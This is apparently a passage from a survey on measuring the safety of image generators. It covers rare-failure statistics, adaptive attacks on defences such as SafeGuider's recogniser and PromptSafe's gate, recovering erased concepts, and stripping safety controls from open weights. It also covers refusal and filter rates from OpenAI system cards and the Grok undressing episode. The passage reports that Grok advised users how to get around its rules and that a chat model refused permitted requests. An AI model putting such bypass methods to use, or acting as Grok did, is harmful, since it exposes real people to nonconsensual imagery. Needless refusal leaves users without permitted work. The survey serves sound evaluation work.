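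Prompts can also be related to each other. *InGuard* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,000 prompts. To create them, a vision-language model described real pictures in both English and Chinese, and a language model then rewrote some descriptions to include cartoon characters. The researchers kept all prompts from the same picture together when they split the data into training and test sets. Anyone who calculates a confidence interval should likewise treat the prompts from one picture as a group.

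For a fixed number of images, generating one image for each of many prompts gives the best estimate of average risk. Generating many images per prompt is useful for finding out how risky particular prompts are.

### Repeated attempts at the same prompt

If a prompt produces an unsafe image with probability q, the chance of at least one unsafe image in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 0.1%, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

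Putting the average rate across prompts into this formula overstates the risk for a typical prompt. The average in *No Safe Dose* was 15.6%, which gives a 93% chance of at least one unsafe image in 16 attempts. Only 43% of the prompts produced one in that many attempts, because the risk was concentrated in some of them.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeating a request changes the chance that a language model answers it harmfully at least once. They used 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Qwen2.5-7B also started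 at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so repetition revealed a difference between two models that had looked alike.

Another model labelled the answers, and more attempts give it more chances to label a safe answer as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would, after 10,000 attempts per request, flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer was safe. Some of the increase may therefore be false alarms. The same would happen in an image test, where detectors often have false-alarm rates of several per cent.

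### Training seeds and generation seeds

The measured rate of unsafe images can also vary when only the random seed changes. *No Safe Dose* trained the same model five times on data without known unsafe images, changing only the random seed. It then tested each model with five generation seeds and 10,000 images per test. The measured rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%.

The first row and first column of the published table are identical, which may be a copying error. Without them, the rates still range from 13.5% to 20.1%. Sampling error would explain a difference of only about one percentage point between two tests of this size. One model had rates of 13.5% and 19.9% with different generation seeds, and the paper does not explain why. If a test reuses the same starting noise for many prompts, its images are not independent, which could produce such a gap.

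The average rate of unsafe images over all 25 tests was 17.7%, with a 95% interval from 16.7% to 18.8%. This interval assumes the tests are independent, although they involve only five trained models. Counting each model once widens it to roughly 15.3% to 20.1%. The paper's main conclusion still holds, because models trained on data with 1.2% unsafe images averaged 21.8%, and their rates varied much less.

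In a separate experiment, two training runs on the clean data agreed almost exactly, at 15.62% and 15.60%. Two runs can evidently agree by chance, so when a paper compares methods by training one model with each, a difference due to luck may look like an improvement. Training seeds matter less to an operator making a claim about one finished model.

However, such a claim holds only until the model changes. When the researchers further trained the clean model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four detectors all classified as safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

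### Estimating failures too rare to count

Importance sampling can estimate small probabilities without millions of tests. The tester samples from a modified model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the modification. If P(x) is the probability of output x under the real model and Q(x) its probability under the modified one, the estimate is

average over samples of [P(x) / Q(x)] · h(x)

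where h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model once in five. Suppose also that every harmful output is 2,000 times as likely under the modified model. Among 500 samples from the modified model, about 100 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimated failure rate of the real model is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

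Angell and colleagues build the modified model by adding a vector to a language model's internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe examples. To keep the weights from varying too much, they mix the modified model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few words. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

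The method can fail without warning. If the modified model rarely produces a kind of harmful output that the real model does produce, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. The comparison with ordinary sampling used 10,000 answers per request, which is too few to check estimates far below one in 10,000. Nazeri and colleagues object that importance sampling gives an estimate without a guarantee. Their method adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it has found, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer if the labels are right. This bound can prove that a model is unsafe, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

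Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory to estimate the risk of requests they have not tested. The method fits a curve to the largest values in a sample and extends it beyond them. They report accurate predictions of both the average and the highest risk among untested requests. The predictions depend on the new requests being similar to the tested ones. In their experiments, ordinary rewording changed the risk of a request by several orders of magnitude.

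All of this work was done on language models, which give the probability of every word they produce, so multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. A diffusion model does not directly give the probability of a finished picture, but some samplers add fresh Gaussian noise at each step. For these, the software can calculate how likely each step was with and without the modification and multiply the ratios. The modified version could be the same safety control with a weaker correction. With an adaptive controller, the software would also have to calculate what the full-strength controller would have done at each step.

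The large number of random values would be a problem. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 pixel image with 16,384 latent numbers, so 50 steps involve about 819,000 random draws. If the modification shifts each draw by 1% of its standard deviation, in directions that have no bearing on safety, the weights vary so much that the number of samples needed grows by a factor of about e⁸². With shifts of 0.1%, the factor is only 2.3. The modification would therefore have to be very slight or affect few of the numbers.

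Many tests of safety guidance use a different kind of sampler, in which only the starting noise is random. Testers would then have to draw the starting noise from a modified distribution, and to know which noise tends to lead to unsafe images. For either kind of sampler, they would also need a detector that works on images from the modified generator, and some prompts that produce unsafe images often enough for testers to check the estimates by ordinary sampling.

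### A test plan for a 0.1% claim

Suppose an operator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of a service's images are unsafe. The operator first fixes the model, the safety control and the sampler settings. An image is again defined as unsafe if two out of three trained reviewers judge it unsafe, so there is no labelling error to correct. The reviewers also record ruined images, since a service that returned only grey rectangles would pass the safety test.

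The prompts must be a fresh random sample of requests, since a list of hostile prompts can give a very different rate. In *No Safe Dose*, 90% of the test prompts are hostile, and the model trained on clean data had an unsafe rate of 18.3% on the hostile prompts and 1.2% on the harmless ones. If 1% of a service's requests were hostile, the overall rate would be about 1.4%, compared with 16.6% on the test set. Most of the images counted in the 1.2% may also be false alarms.

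The software generates one image per sampled request, with a fresh random seed. In the simplest plan, reviewers check 2,995 images and the service passes if none is unsafe. But a service with a true rate of 0.03%, well within the limit, would pass only 41% of the time. A larger test that allows a few unsafe images is fairer to such a service but takes more work.

| Plan | Images | Unsafe images allowed | Human judgements | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.03% |
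|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see every image | 2,995 | 0 | About 9,000 | 41% |
| Reviewers see every image | 10,600 | 5 | About 32,000 | 90% |
| Detector first, reviewers see flagged images | 13,600 | 5 | About 6,500 | 83% |

The third plan uses a detector to reduce the work. Reviewers check every flagged image, so false alarms add work but only misses can affect the result. The operator has to measure the miss rate separately. In this example, reviewers label 1,500 images from hostile prompts and find 300 unsafe ones, of which the detector missed 30. The miss rate is at most 14%, with 97.5% confidence.

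The operator next runs the detector on 13,600 images from ordinary requests. If it flags 5% of them, the reviewers have 680 images to check. Five confirmed unsafe images give an upper bound of 0.086% on images that are both flagged and unsafe, again with 97.5% confidence. Dividing by the 86% of unsafe images that the detector catches gives

0.086% / 0.86 = 0.1%

Each of the two bounds can be wrong with a probability of 2.5%, so together they give the required 95% confidence.

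The saving depends on the detector missing no larger a share of the rare failures on ordinary requests than it did of the failures on hostile prompts. This is doubtful if the developers used the same detector, or a similar one, to train or steer the safety control, because the remaining unsafe images may be mostly those the detector misses.

The operator could test the assumption by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged images. But to show with 97.5% confidence that at most 0.05% of unflagged images are unsafe, the reviewers would have to check about 7,400 and find none unsafe. That is more than twice as many as in the simplest plan, so the detector saves no work unless the operator has good reason to trust its miss rate.

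## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most of the hostile prompts in the benchmark experiments came from transferred attacks, which were designed for other systems. An adaptive attacker studies the defence under test and designs an attack for it. A defence can block nearly all the transferred prompts and still do little to stop an adaptive attacker.

A filter that blocked only the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts would have an attack success rate of 0% on that benchmark, but it wouldn't block any new prompt. Real defences generalise better than this filter, but a test on old prompts alone can't show how much better. Calibration doesn't solve the problem either, because prompts that an attacker writes after studying the defence are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

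### The precedent in image classification

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all accepted at the ICLR conference that year, and circumvented seven. Those seven had made the usual search for adversarial examples fail, but the examples still existed.

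Adaptive tests then became standard, but researchers testing their own defences often missed attacks that worked. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed those defences had tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot be automated because each defence needs an attack tailored to it.

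*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that the defences that survive adaptive tests have serious drawbacks. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not protect against other kinds of attack. Certified defences come with a proof, but it usually covers only changes too small for anyone to see. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that fooled certified defences. Such an attack doesn't refute the proof if it makes larger changes than the proof covers.

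Defences for image generators may fail more or less often than defences for classifiers did, because the attacks differ. Someone attacking a classifier usually has to keep the picture looking the same, while someone attacking a generator can type anything. But text is harder to search than pixels, because a letter cannot change by a tiny amount.

### SafeGuider

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested their defence, *SafeGuider*, against attackers with full knowledge of it and access to the generator's parameters. Before generation starts, a small classifier called the recogniser scores the encoded prompt for safety. If the score is too low, SafeGuider looks for words to remove until the prompt scores as safe but still resembles the original, then generates an image from the remaining words.

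The test used P4D, a set of attack prompts meant to produce nudity. They succeeded 87.2% of the time against Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a defence and 0.46% of the time with SafeGuider. Fifteen variants of a simple adaptive attack did no better, and a more elaborate one reached 1.84% at most. Prompts that got past the recogniser tended to lose their harmful content. When the attack aimed only to get past the recogniser, 7.3% of the prompts did so, but only 13.3% of those produced harmful images.

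The published percentages correspond to a set of 218 prompts, so 1.84% means that four prompts worked. An attacker needs only one and can share it with others. If every new prompt had an independent 1.84% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 would have an 84% chance of finding at least one that worked.

The 1.84% also leaves out unsafe images from prompts that the recogniser catches. SafeGuider rewrites these prompts and still returns an image. In another test on P4D, Qi and colleagues found that SafeGuider removed 82.6% of the nudity that NudeNet had detected, so about 17% remained. The adaptive attacks targeted the recogniser, not the rewriting.

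The recogniser also had an advantage, because Qi and colleagues had trained it partly on MMA-Diffusion prompts and their more elaborate attack extended MMA-Diffusion. They found that a direct change to the encoded prompt could get past the recogniser, but dismissed this attack because no typed prompt would produce that encoding. That is a good reason to ignore the attack for an online service, but the attacker they describe has access to the model's parameters and may be able to change the encoding directly.

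*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, retested SafeGuider by running NudeNet on the images users would receive. On Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, 22% of the images were unsafe, whereas Qi and colleagues had reported that 0.01% of such prompts got past the recogniser. Both results can be right, since one counts images and the other counts prompts. On prompts that describe unsafe scenes in harmless words, the share of unsafe images was 37%. Nobody had designed these prompts specifically for SafeGuider. *AEGIS* had an interest in the comparison, and it developed its own defence using prompts of the second kind.

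### PromptSafe and attacks on the gate

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked the adaptive part of their own system, *PromptSafe*. The system adds a trained vector to the encoded prompt to steer generation away from unsafe content. A small network, the gate, estimates how dangerous the prompt is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies the vector by this estimate.

The attackers knew how the defence worked and could alter numbers inside it. Each attack ran for 20 rounds. An attack on the vector's training raised the share of unsafe images from 6.25% to 9.13%, and an attack on the gate raised it to 11.00%. The gate's average estimate fell from 0.99 to 0.59 for malicious prompts and rose from 0.07 to 0.34 for harmless ones. Harmless images therefore received more correction than they needed, and the CLIP score fell from 26.1 to 24.6.

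PromptSafe has a gate that attackers can target, unlike a defence of fixed strength. If they drive the gate's estimate to zero, PromptSafe makes no correction and the user gets the same image as from the undefended model. In Jing and colleagues' main test, 38.2% of the undefended model's images were unsafe, compared with 2.4% under PromptSafe. An average estimate of 0.59 leaves more than half of the correction in place, which may be why the rate rose only to 11%. A longer or better attack could raise it further.

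Other adaptive controllers have the same weakness. SP-Guard makes no correction when its danger score is zero or below, and SafeGuide's policy can set a low, flat curve for a prompt it classifies as harmless. An attacker can therefore try to get the controller to classify a dangerous prompt as harmless.

Users of an online service cannot alter numbers inside the system, so these two attacks assume more access than most users have. Jing and colleagues also tried 200 typed prompts from two published attacks. With PromptSafe, the share of unsafe images fell from 13.75% to 1.25% for one attack and from 8.40% to 0.42% for the other. But both of these prompt attacks usually failed even without a defence, so the results provide little evidence of how well PromptSafe would work against a strong attack.

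### SAGE

SAGE is the version of DES that Yousaf and colleagues modified to recover the lost image quality. Transferred attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average against SAGE and 67.6% against the undefended model. They also tested an attack they describe as adaptive and white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters. They generated two images from each of 310 prompts and checked them with three detectors. Depending on the detector, the attack succeeded 84.5% to 95.5% of the time against the undefended model and 1.3% to 2.3% of the time against SAGE.

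The attack works on the undefended model, so its failure against SAGE is informative. However, Yousaf and colleagues do not say whether the prompts were rebuilt for SAGE's retrained encoder. If the prompts were fitted to the original encoder, this was another transferred attack.

SAGE also did worse on a newer model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, transferred attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time on average. The rate for Ring-A-Bell was 30.8%, compared with 2.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A low attack success rate on one model is therefore weak evidence about the same method on another.

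### How hard the evaluations tried

The table compares success rates with and without the adaptive attack. For PromptSafe, the rates are shares of unsafe images.

| Defence | Attackers' knowledge and access | Effort | Without adaptive attack | With adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider | Full knowledge of generator and defence | 218 prompts, several versions of the attack | 0.46% | At most 1.84% |
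| PromptSafe, training of the vector | Full knowledge, access to internal values | 20 rounds | 6.25% | 9.13% |
| PromptSafe, gate | Full knowledge, access to internal values | 20 rounds | 6.25% | 11.00% |
| SAGE | Described as white-box | 310 prompts, two images each | 1.2%, on other prompts | 1.3% to 2.3% |

In every case, the team that built the defence also ran the attack. These teams deserve credit, since many papers on adaptive control report only transferred attacks. But a team that wants its defence to succeed has little reason to keep searching after an attack fails, and the thirteen classification defences had also been tested by their own developers.

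Some papers leave adaptive attackers to future work. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026) do so in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* because they regard such attackers as a topic for research on attacks. Their method adjusts a generator's attention, the internal weights that link words to parts of the picture, when those weights resemble patterns typical of unsafe images. They say the method has "intrinsic robustness", but acknowledge that adaptive attackers might work out which patterns it looks for.

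Even prompts from the older SneakyPrompt attack produced nudity in 70.5% of images with the defence and in 81.5% without it. This was a hard test because the generator had an add-on trained to produce explicit images. A claim of robustness still needs a test against an attacker who knows the defence.

### Whether erased knowledge is still there

An attack may fail because the model can no longer draw the unsafe content or because something steers it away from content it could still draw. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases for seven methods that erase a concept by changing a model's weights. In what they call guidance-based avoidance, the model learns to avoid the concept when prompted for it but keeps its knowledge of it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept at all.

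The researchers erased ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then looked for remaining knowledge of them. They searched for prompts and encoded inputs that would bring the concept back. They gave the model visual context, either a picture with a part missing or an unfinished image begun by the original model. They also added noise during generation so that the process could stray from its usual path. Finally, they tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger.

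The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts, which the model should still draw correctly.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt search | Encoded-input search | Unfinished image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
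| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods seem to have erased the concept. The other probes often bring it back in UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues classify as avoidance methods. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, comes closest to removal. RECE looks strong when tested only with the prompt search, but the search over encoded inputs recovered the concept in more than half of the images. STEREO resisted both searches but often completed the concept when given an image that the original model had taken through 10 of 50 steps.

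The most thorough erasure methods also did the most damage to other concepts. This damage may partly explain their low scores, since a model that generates poor images of everything will also generate poor images of the erased concept. Lu and colleagues show examples, even for gradient ascent and STEREO, in which added noise brought back a church after both searches had failed.

Results for pictures with a missing part are harder to interpret because the classifier judged the whole completed picture, including the parts that the model had not drawn. It recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of these pictures for every method.

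None of the thirteen concepts was nudity or violence, so the exact rates may not apply to unsafe content. Other research supports the general finding. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that erasure works reliably on basic prompts, but erased concepts reappeared more than 90% of the time in some tests where the attacker had full access and could supply inputs other than text. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) notes that many erasure methods leave traces of the concept.

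Safe Latent Diffusion and SP-Guard leave the generator's weights unchanged, so the model can still generate unsafe content. In the terms of Lu and colleagues, this is avoidance by design. An online service can still be hard to attack, because attackers have to find a typed prompt that the controller misjudges. But once they find one, nothing in the model itself limits what it can draw. Erasing concepts from the weights as well would add a second barrier, but it would also do some damage to harmless images.

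### Removing the control from open weights

People who run a published model on their own computers can set the strength of the safety correction to zero or delete it from the code. Lu and colleagues make this point about steering during generation in general, and cite a 2022 tutorial advertised as a way to remove a safety filter in five seconds. An attack success rate is irrelevant to these users because they have disabled the control.

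Changes to the weights are harder to reverse than changes to a setting in the code, but people can undo them with adapters, small add-on networks that take little compute to train. Azam and colleagues tested five existing methods for erasing or editing concepts on the generator FLUX.1-dev with an adapter for explicit images. Without any defence, 56.3% of the images from user prompts contained nudity. With the five methods, the rate was between 47.2% and 59.4%, and two of them increased it slightly.

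Azam and colleagues' own method reduced the rate to 39.6%, but they assume "trusted safety operation", meaning that someone reliable runs the control. People who install an adapter to get explicit images have no reason to keep the control on. The method is more useful to a website that runs the generator itself but lets customers add their own adapters.

For an open model, a worst-case guarantee can therefore cover only people who leave the control in place. Such a guarantee is still useful, because many users do not want unsafe images but may get them by accident.

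### What a successful or failed attack proves

SafeGuider's four successful prompts disprove total exclusion if NudeNet labelled the images correctly. A single unsafe image may be due to chance, so it can be consistent with a per-prompt bound of 0.1%, but five unsafe images in ten fresh attempts at the same prompt would make that bound implausible. The attempts must be fresh because an attacker who has tried thousands of combinations of prompt and seed will report the luckiest one. Even if a prompt produces unsafe images this often, a guarantee on average risk can still hold if users rarely send it.

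A failed attack supports a much narrower conclusion. If 300 independent runs of one attack all fail, its success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the labels are right. This bound does not apply to other attacks, as the results for RECE show. The 2.3% success rate against SCORE likewise applies only to the attack prompts tested.

Readers can learn more from failed attacks when they know the attacker's budget, including the number of attempts and the computing time. Testers can also report how the attack success rate changes with effort. PromptSafe's rate of 11.00% after 20 rounds would be more reassuring if it were still 11% after 2,000.

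The attack also has to work when the defence is absent. P4D passes this check, with a success rate of 87.2% on the undefended model, while the two typed-prompt attacks used against PromptSafe barely pass. Testers can also check the attack on PromptSafe's gate by letting it make changes of any size. It should then switch off the correction and raise the unsafe rate close to that of the undefended model. If it can't, the attack is faulty, and testers can learn nothing about the defence from its failure under stricter limits.

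Independent testers should run at least some of the attacks, with access to the code and the trained weights. They need to attack the whole system and count every unsafe image a user would receive, including those from rewritten prompts. The images should be labelled by people or by a detector that played no part in the defence. Otherwise an attack that fools the detector will be counted as a failure even when it has produced an unsafe image.

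## Evidence from image generators in public use

Companies that run image generators see real requests and can test their complete systems, including filters that academic experiments leave out. Some publish the results in system cards, which are documents released with a model. When a public generator fails badly, journalists, researchers and regulators also produce evidence.

### OpenAI's system cards

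In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The generator is autoregressive rather than a diffusion model, so it produces a picture in sequence, much as a language model writes text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes several layers of protection. The chat model can refuse a request, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded picture, and further classifiers and a reasoning model check the finished image before the user sees it. None of these layers corrects the picture during generation, so the addendum's results are evidence about refusals and filters, not about adaptive safety control.

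OpenAI tested the system with three sets of prompts. Outside testers wrote the first set while trying to get around the safeguards, software generated the second, and the third was meant to reflect real use. An automated grader checked whether the output broke OpenAI's policies and whether the system refused requests that the policies allow.

| Prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, filters and chat model | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, filters and chat model |
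|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated by software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Letting the chat model refuse made the system somewhat safer on the testers' prompts but more than doubled wrongful refusals. Few academic papers on safety guidance report wrongful refusals, because their methods always return an image.

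The unsafe rate is highest for real-world scenarios, at 6.8%, and OpenAI does not explain why. The card describes this set as representative of production, but also as a collection of examples from across the safety categories. A set chosen that way probably contains a far larger share of sensitive requests than ordinary traffic, so 6.8% is unlikely to be the unsafe rate for all users. The card does not give the number of prompts in the set.

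The outside testers could adapt their prompts to the system they were testing. However, OpenAI obtained the published rates by replaying thousands of the testers' saved conversations, so those rates come from a test with transferred attacks.

Some categories were very small. The testers' set contained only 25 examples of instructions for illicit activities, and the card gives a score of 99.9% safe for that category. A count of passes out of 25 cannot produce that number, so the score must involve another calculation or a rounding convention. Even if all 25 passed, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate would be 11%.

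### What each filter catches

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a later generator, is more informative because it gives counts for each layer. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and let the model generate a picture for each, even if a filter would have stopped it. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to label it safe or unsafe. OpenAI then checked which unsafe pictures the filters would have caught. It repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request before generating a picture.

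| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

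Thinking mode and standard mode have almost the same unsafe rate after filtering. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn hostile requests into harmless pictures, so it produced far fewer unsafe images than standard mode, but the filters missed three times as large a share of them. Publishing only the filters' detection rate would therefore make thinking mode look much worse than standard mode, and publishing only the unsafe rate before filtering would make it look much better.

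The counts also show why developers cannot simply multiply two filters' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss. In standard mode, the image filter missed 87 of the 685 unsafe pictures and the prompt filter missed 156. If the misses were independent, both filters would have missed about 20 of the same pictures. Both missed 27, so pictures that got past one filter were somewhat more likely to get past the other. In thinking mode, both filters missed 58, close to the 56 expected if the misses were independent.

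The card gives no confidence interval, but one can be calculated from the counts. For standard mode, the 95% upper bound is about 1.2% for prompts drawn from the same source as the test set. This bound assumes that the grader's labels are correct. Taking ten judgements from one model reduces its random mistakes but not its consistent ones, and the card does not compare the grader's labels with human labels. If the grader and the image filter fail on the same kinds of picture, those failures do not appear in the table.

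### The same model with two unsafe rates

In September 2026 OpenAI replaced this generator with two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), 1.09% of hostile prompts led to an unsafe image that reached the user with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare. OpenAI also tested Images 2.0 for comparison and found a rate of 1.64%, nearly double the 0.87% in the earlier card. The prompts, the grading or the filters may have changed between the two tests, but the second card doesn't explain the difference.

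The lower rate for Sunburst could be due to chance. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and uses only the prompts where their results differ. None of the differences in the share of unsafe images shown was statistically significant.

The card gives percentages by category without the number of prompts, but the percentages are enough to estimate roughly how small some categories were. For sexual content, the unsafe rate fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. All nine percentages in that category fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean the number of unsafe images fell from four to one. For extremism, Sunburst's unsafe rate was 0.00%, and the percentages fit a set of 39 prompts or a multiple of 39. If there were 39 prompts, finding no unsafe images is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.4%.

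None of the three cards gives a confidence interval or offers a guarantee. The two later cards warn that the rates don't reflect ordinary traffic. The card for Images 2.5 adds that automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the configurations tested. By early November, OpenAI had released a newer version, Images 2.6, for which its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card.

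### Small rates at large scale

A service that generates ten million images a day with an unsafe rate of 0.01% produces 1,000 unsafe images a day. To reduce that to one a day, the operator would need a rate of one in ten million. To confirm that rate by sampling with 95% confidence, the operator would have to test about 30 million images and find none unsafe.

Ten million images a day is modest by current standards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than three billion images a week in September, and Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reported four billion a week by November. The November figure is about 570 million a day, so a rate of 0.01% would mean about 57,000 unsafe images daily.

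OpenAI's published rates cannot replace the 0.01% in this calculation, because they apply to hostile prompts. If one request in 10,000 resembled the prompts in the Images 2.5 test, and Sunburst's 1.09% rate held for those requests, they would produce about 620 unsafe images a day. If one request in 100 did, they would produce about 62,000. OpenAI's cards do not include the share of requests that are hostile, so the number of unsafe images users receive could also fall outside this range.

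### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in December 2025 also owned the social network X. Late that month, users found that they could reply to someone's photograph on X, ask Grok's public account to undress the person or put them in a bikini, and have the result posted publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

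In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The total came from a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one that detected women and one that classified whether the image was sexual, and people then checked a selection. From this, they estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

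The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok made over a slightly longer period. With the help of AI, the group classified 12,995 images in the sample as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of people who were probably children. Scaled to all 4.6 million images, these counts give estimates of about 3.0 million and 23,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts.

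The two estimates differ by 1.2 million. The Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children, and its definition covered anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Sampling error explains little of the difference, since the margin on the larger estimate is only about 30,000 images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the prompts, so its count combines altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which does not account for any mistakes in judging age.

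The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, the group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied requests for images in a sample of about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. This sample is small, but it provides direct evidence about consent, which counts of images cannot.

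### What the company changed and what later tests found

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 3 January 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. A chatbot can write such a post whether or not the company is working on a fix, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI knew or did.

X made the first confirmed change on 8 January, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still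 make sexual images in private.

In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told they did not consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Virginia state investigators reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes advised users how to get around them. A June investigation found explicit images still on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Those images may be old, so the finding shows a failure to remove content but not necessarily a failure of the generator in June.

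The company, now part of Musk's SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, disputes that it was careless and maintains that it tightened its protections promptly once it learned of the misuse. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* reports the company's statement that automated classifiers screen prompts and review outputs. OpenAI describes the same kinds of layer, but the company's statement includes no performance rates.

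### Causes that a benchmark does not test

The usual benchmarks for safety guidance, such as I2P and Ring-A-Bell, consist of written prompts. On X, the typical input was a photograph of a real person with a short, plainly worded request, and nobody needed an attack algorithm. The tests in OpenAI's cards are closer to this, since some of the software-generated ones for GPT-4o included uploaded pictures. But the card for Images 2.5 gives no separate rate for compromising depictions of real people, because it groups them in an "other" category with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards.

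Consent is a harder problem because an operator usually does not know who is depicted or whether they agreed. A picture of a woman in a swimsuit is harmless if she asked for it but abusive if a stranger made it from her profile photograph. An operator can avoid having to judge consent by adopting a broader rule, such as refusing every request to undress a real person, but it would then also refuse some people who want to edit pictures of themselves.

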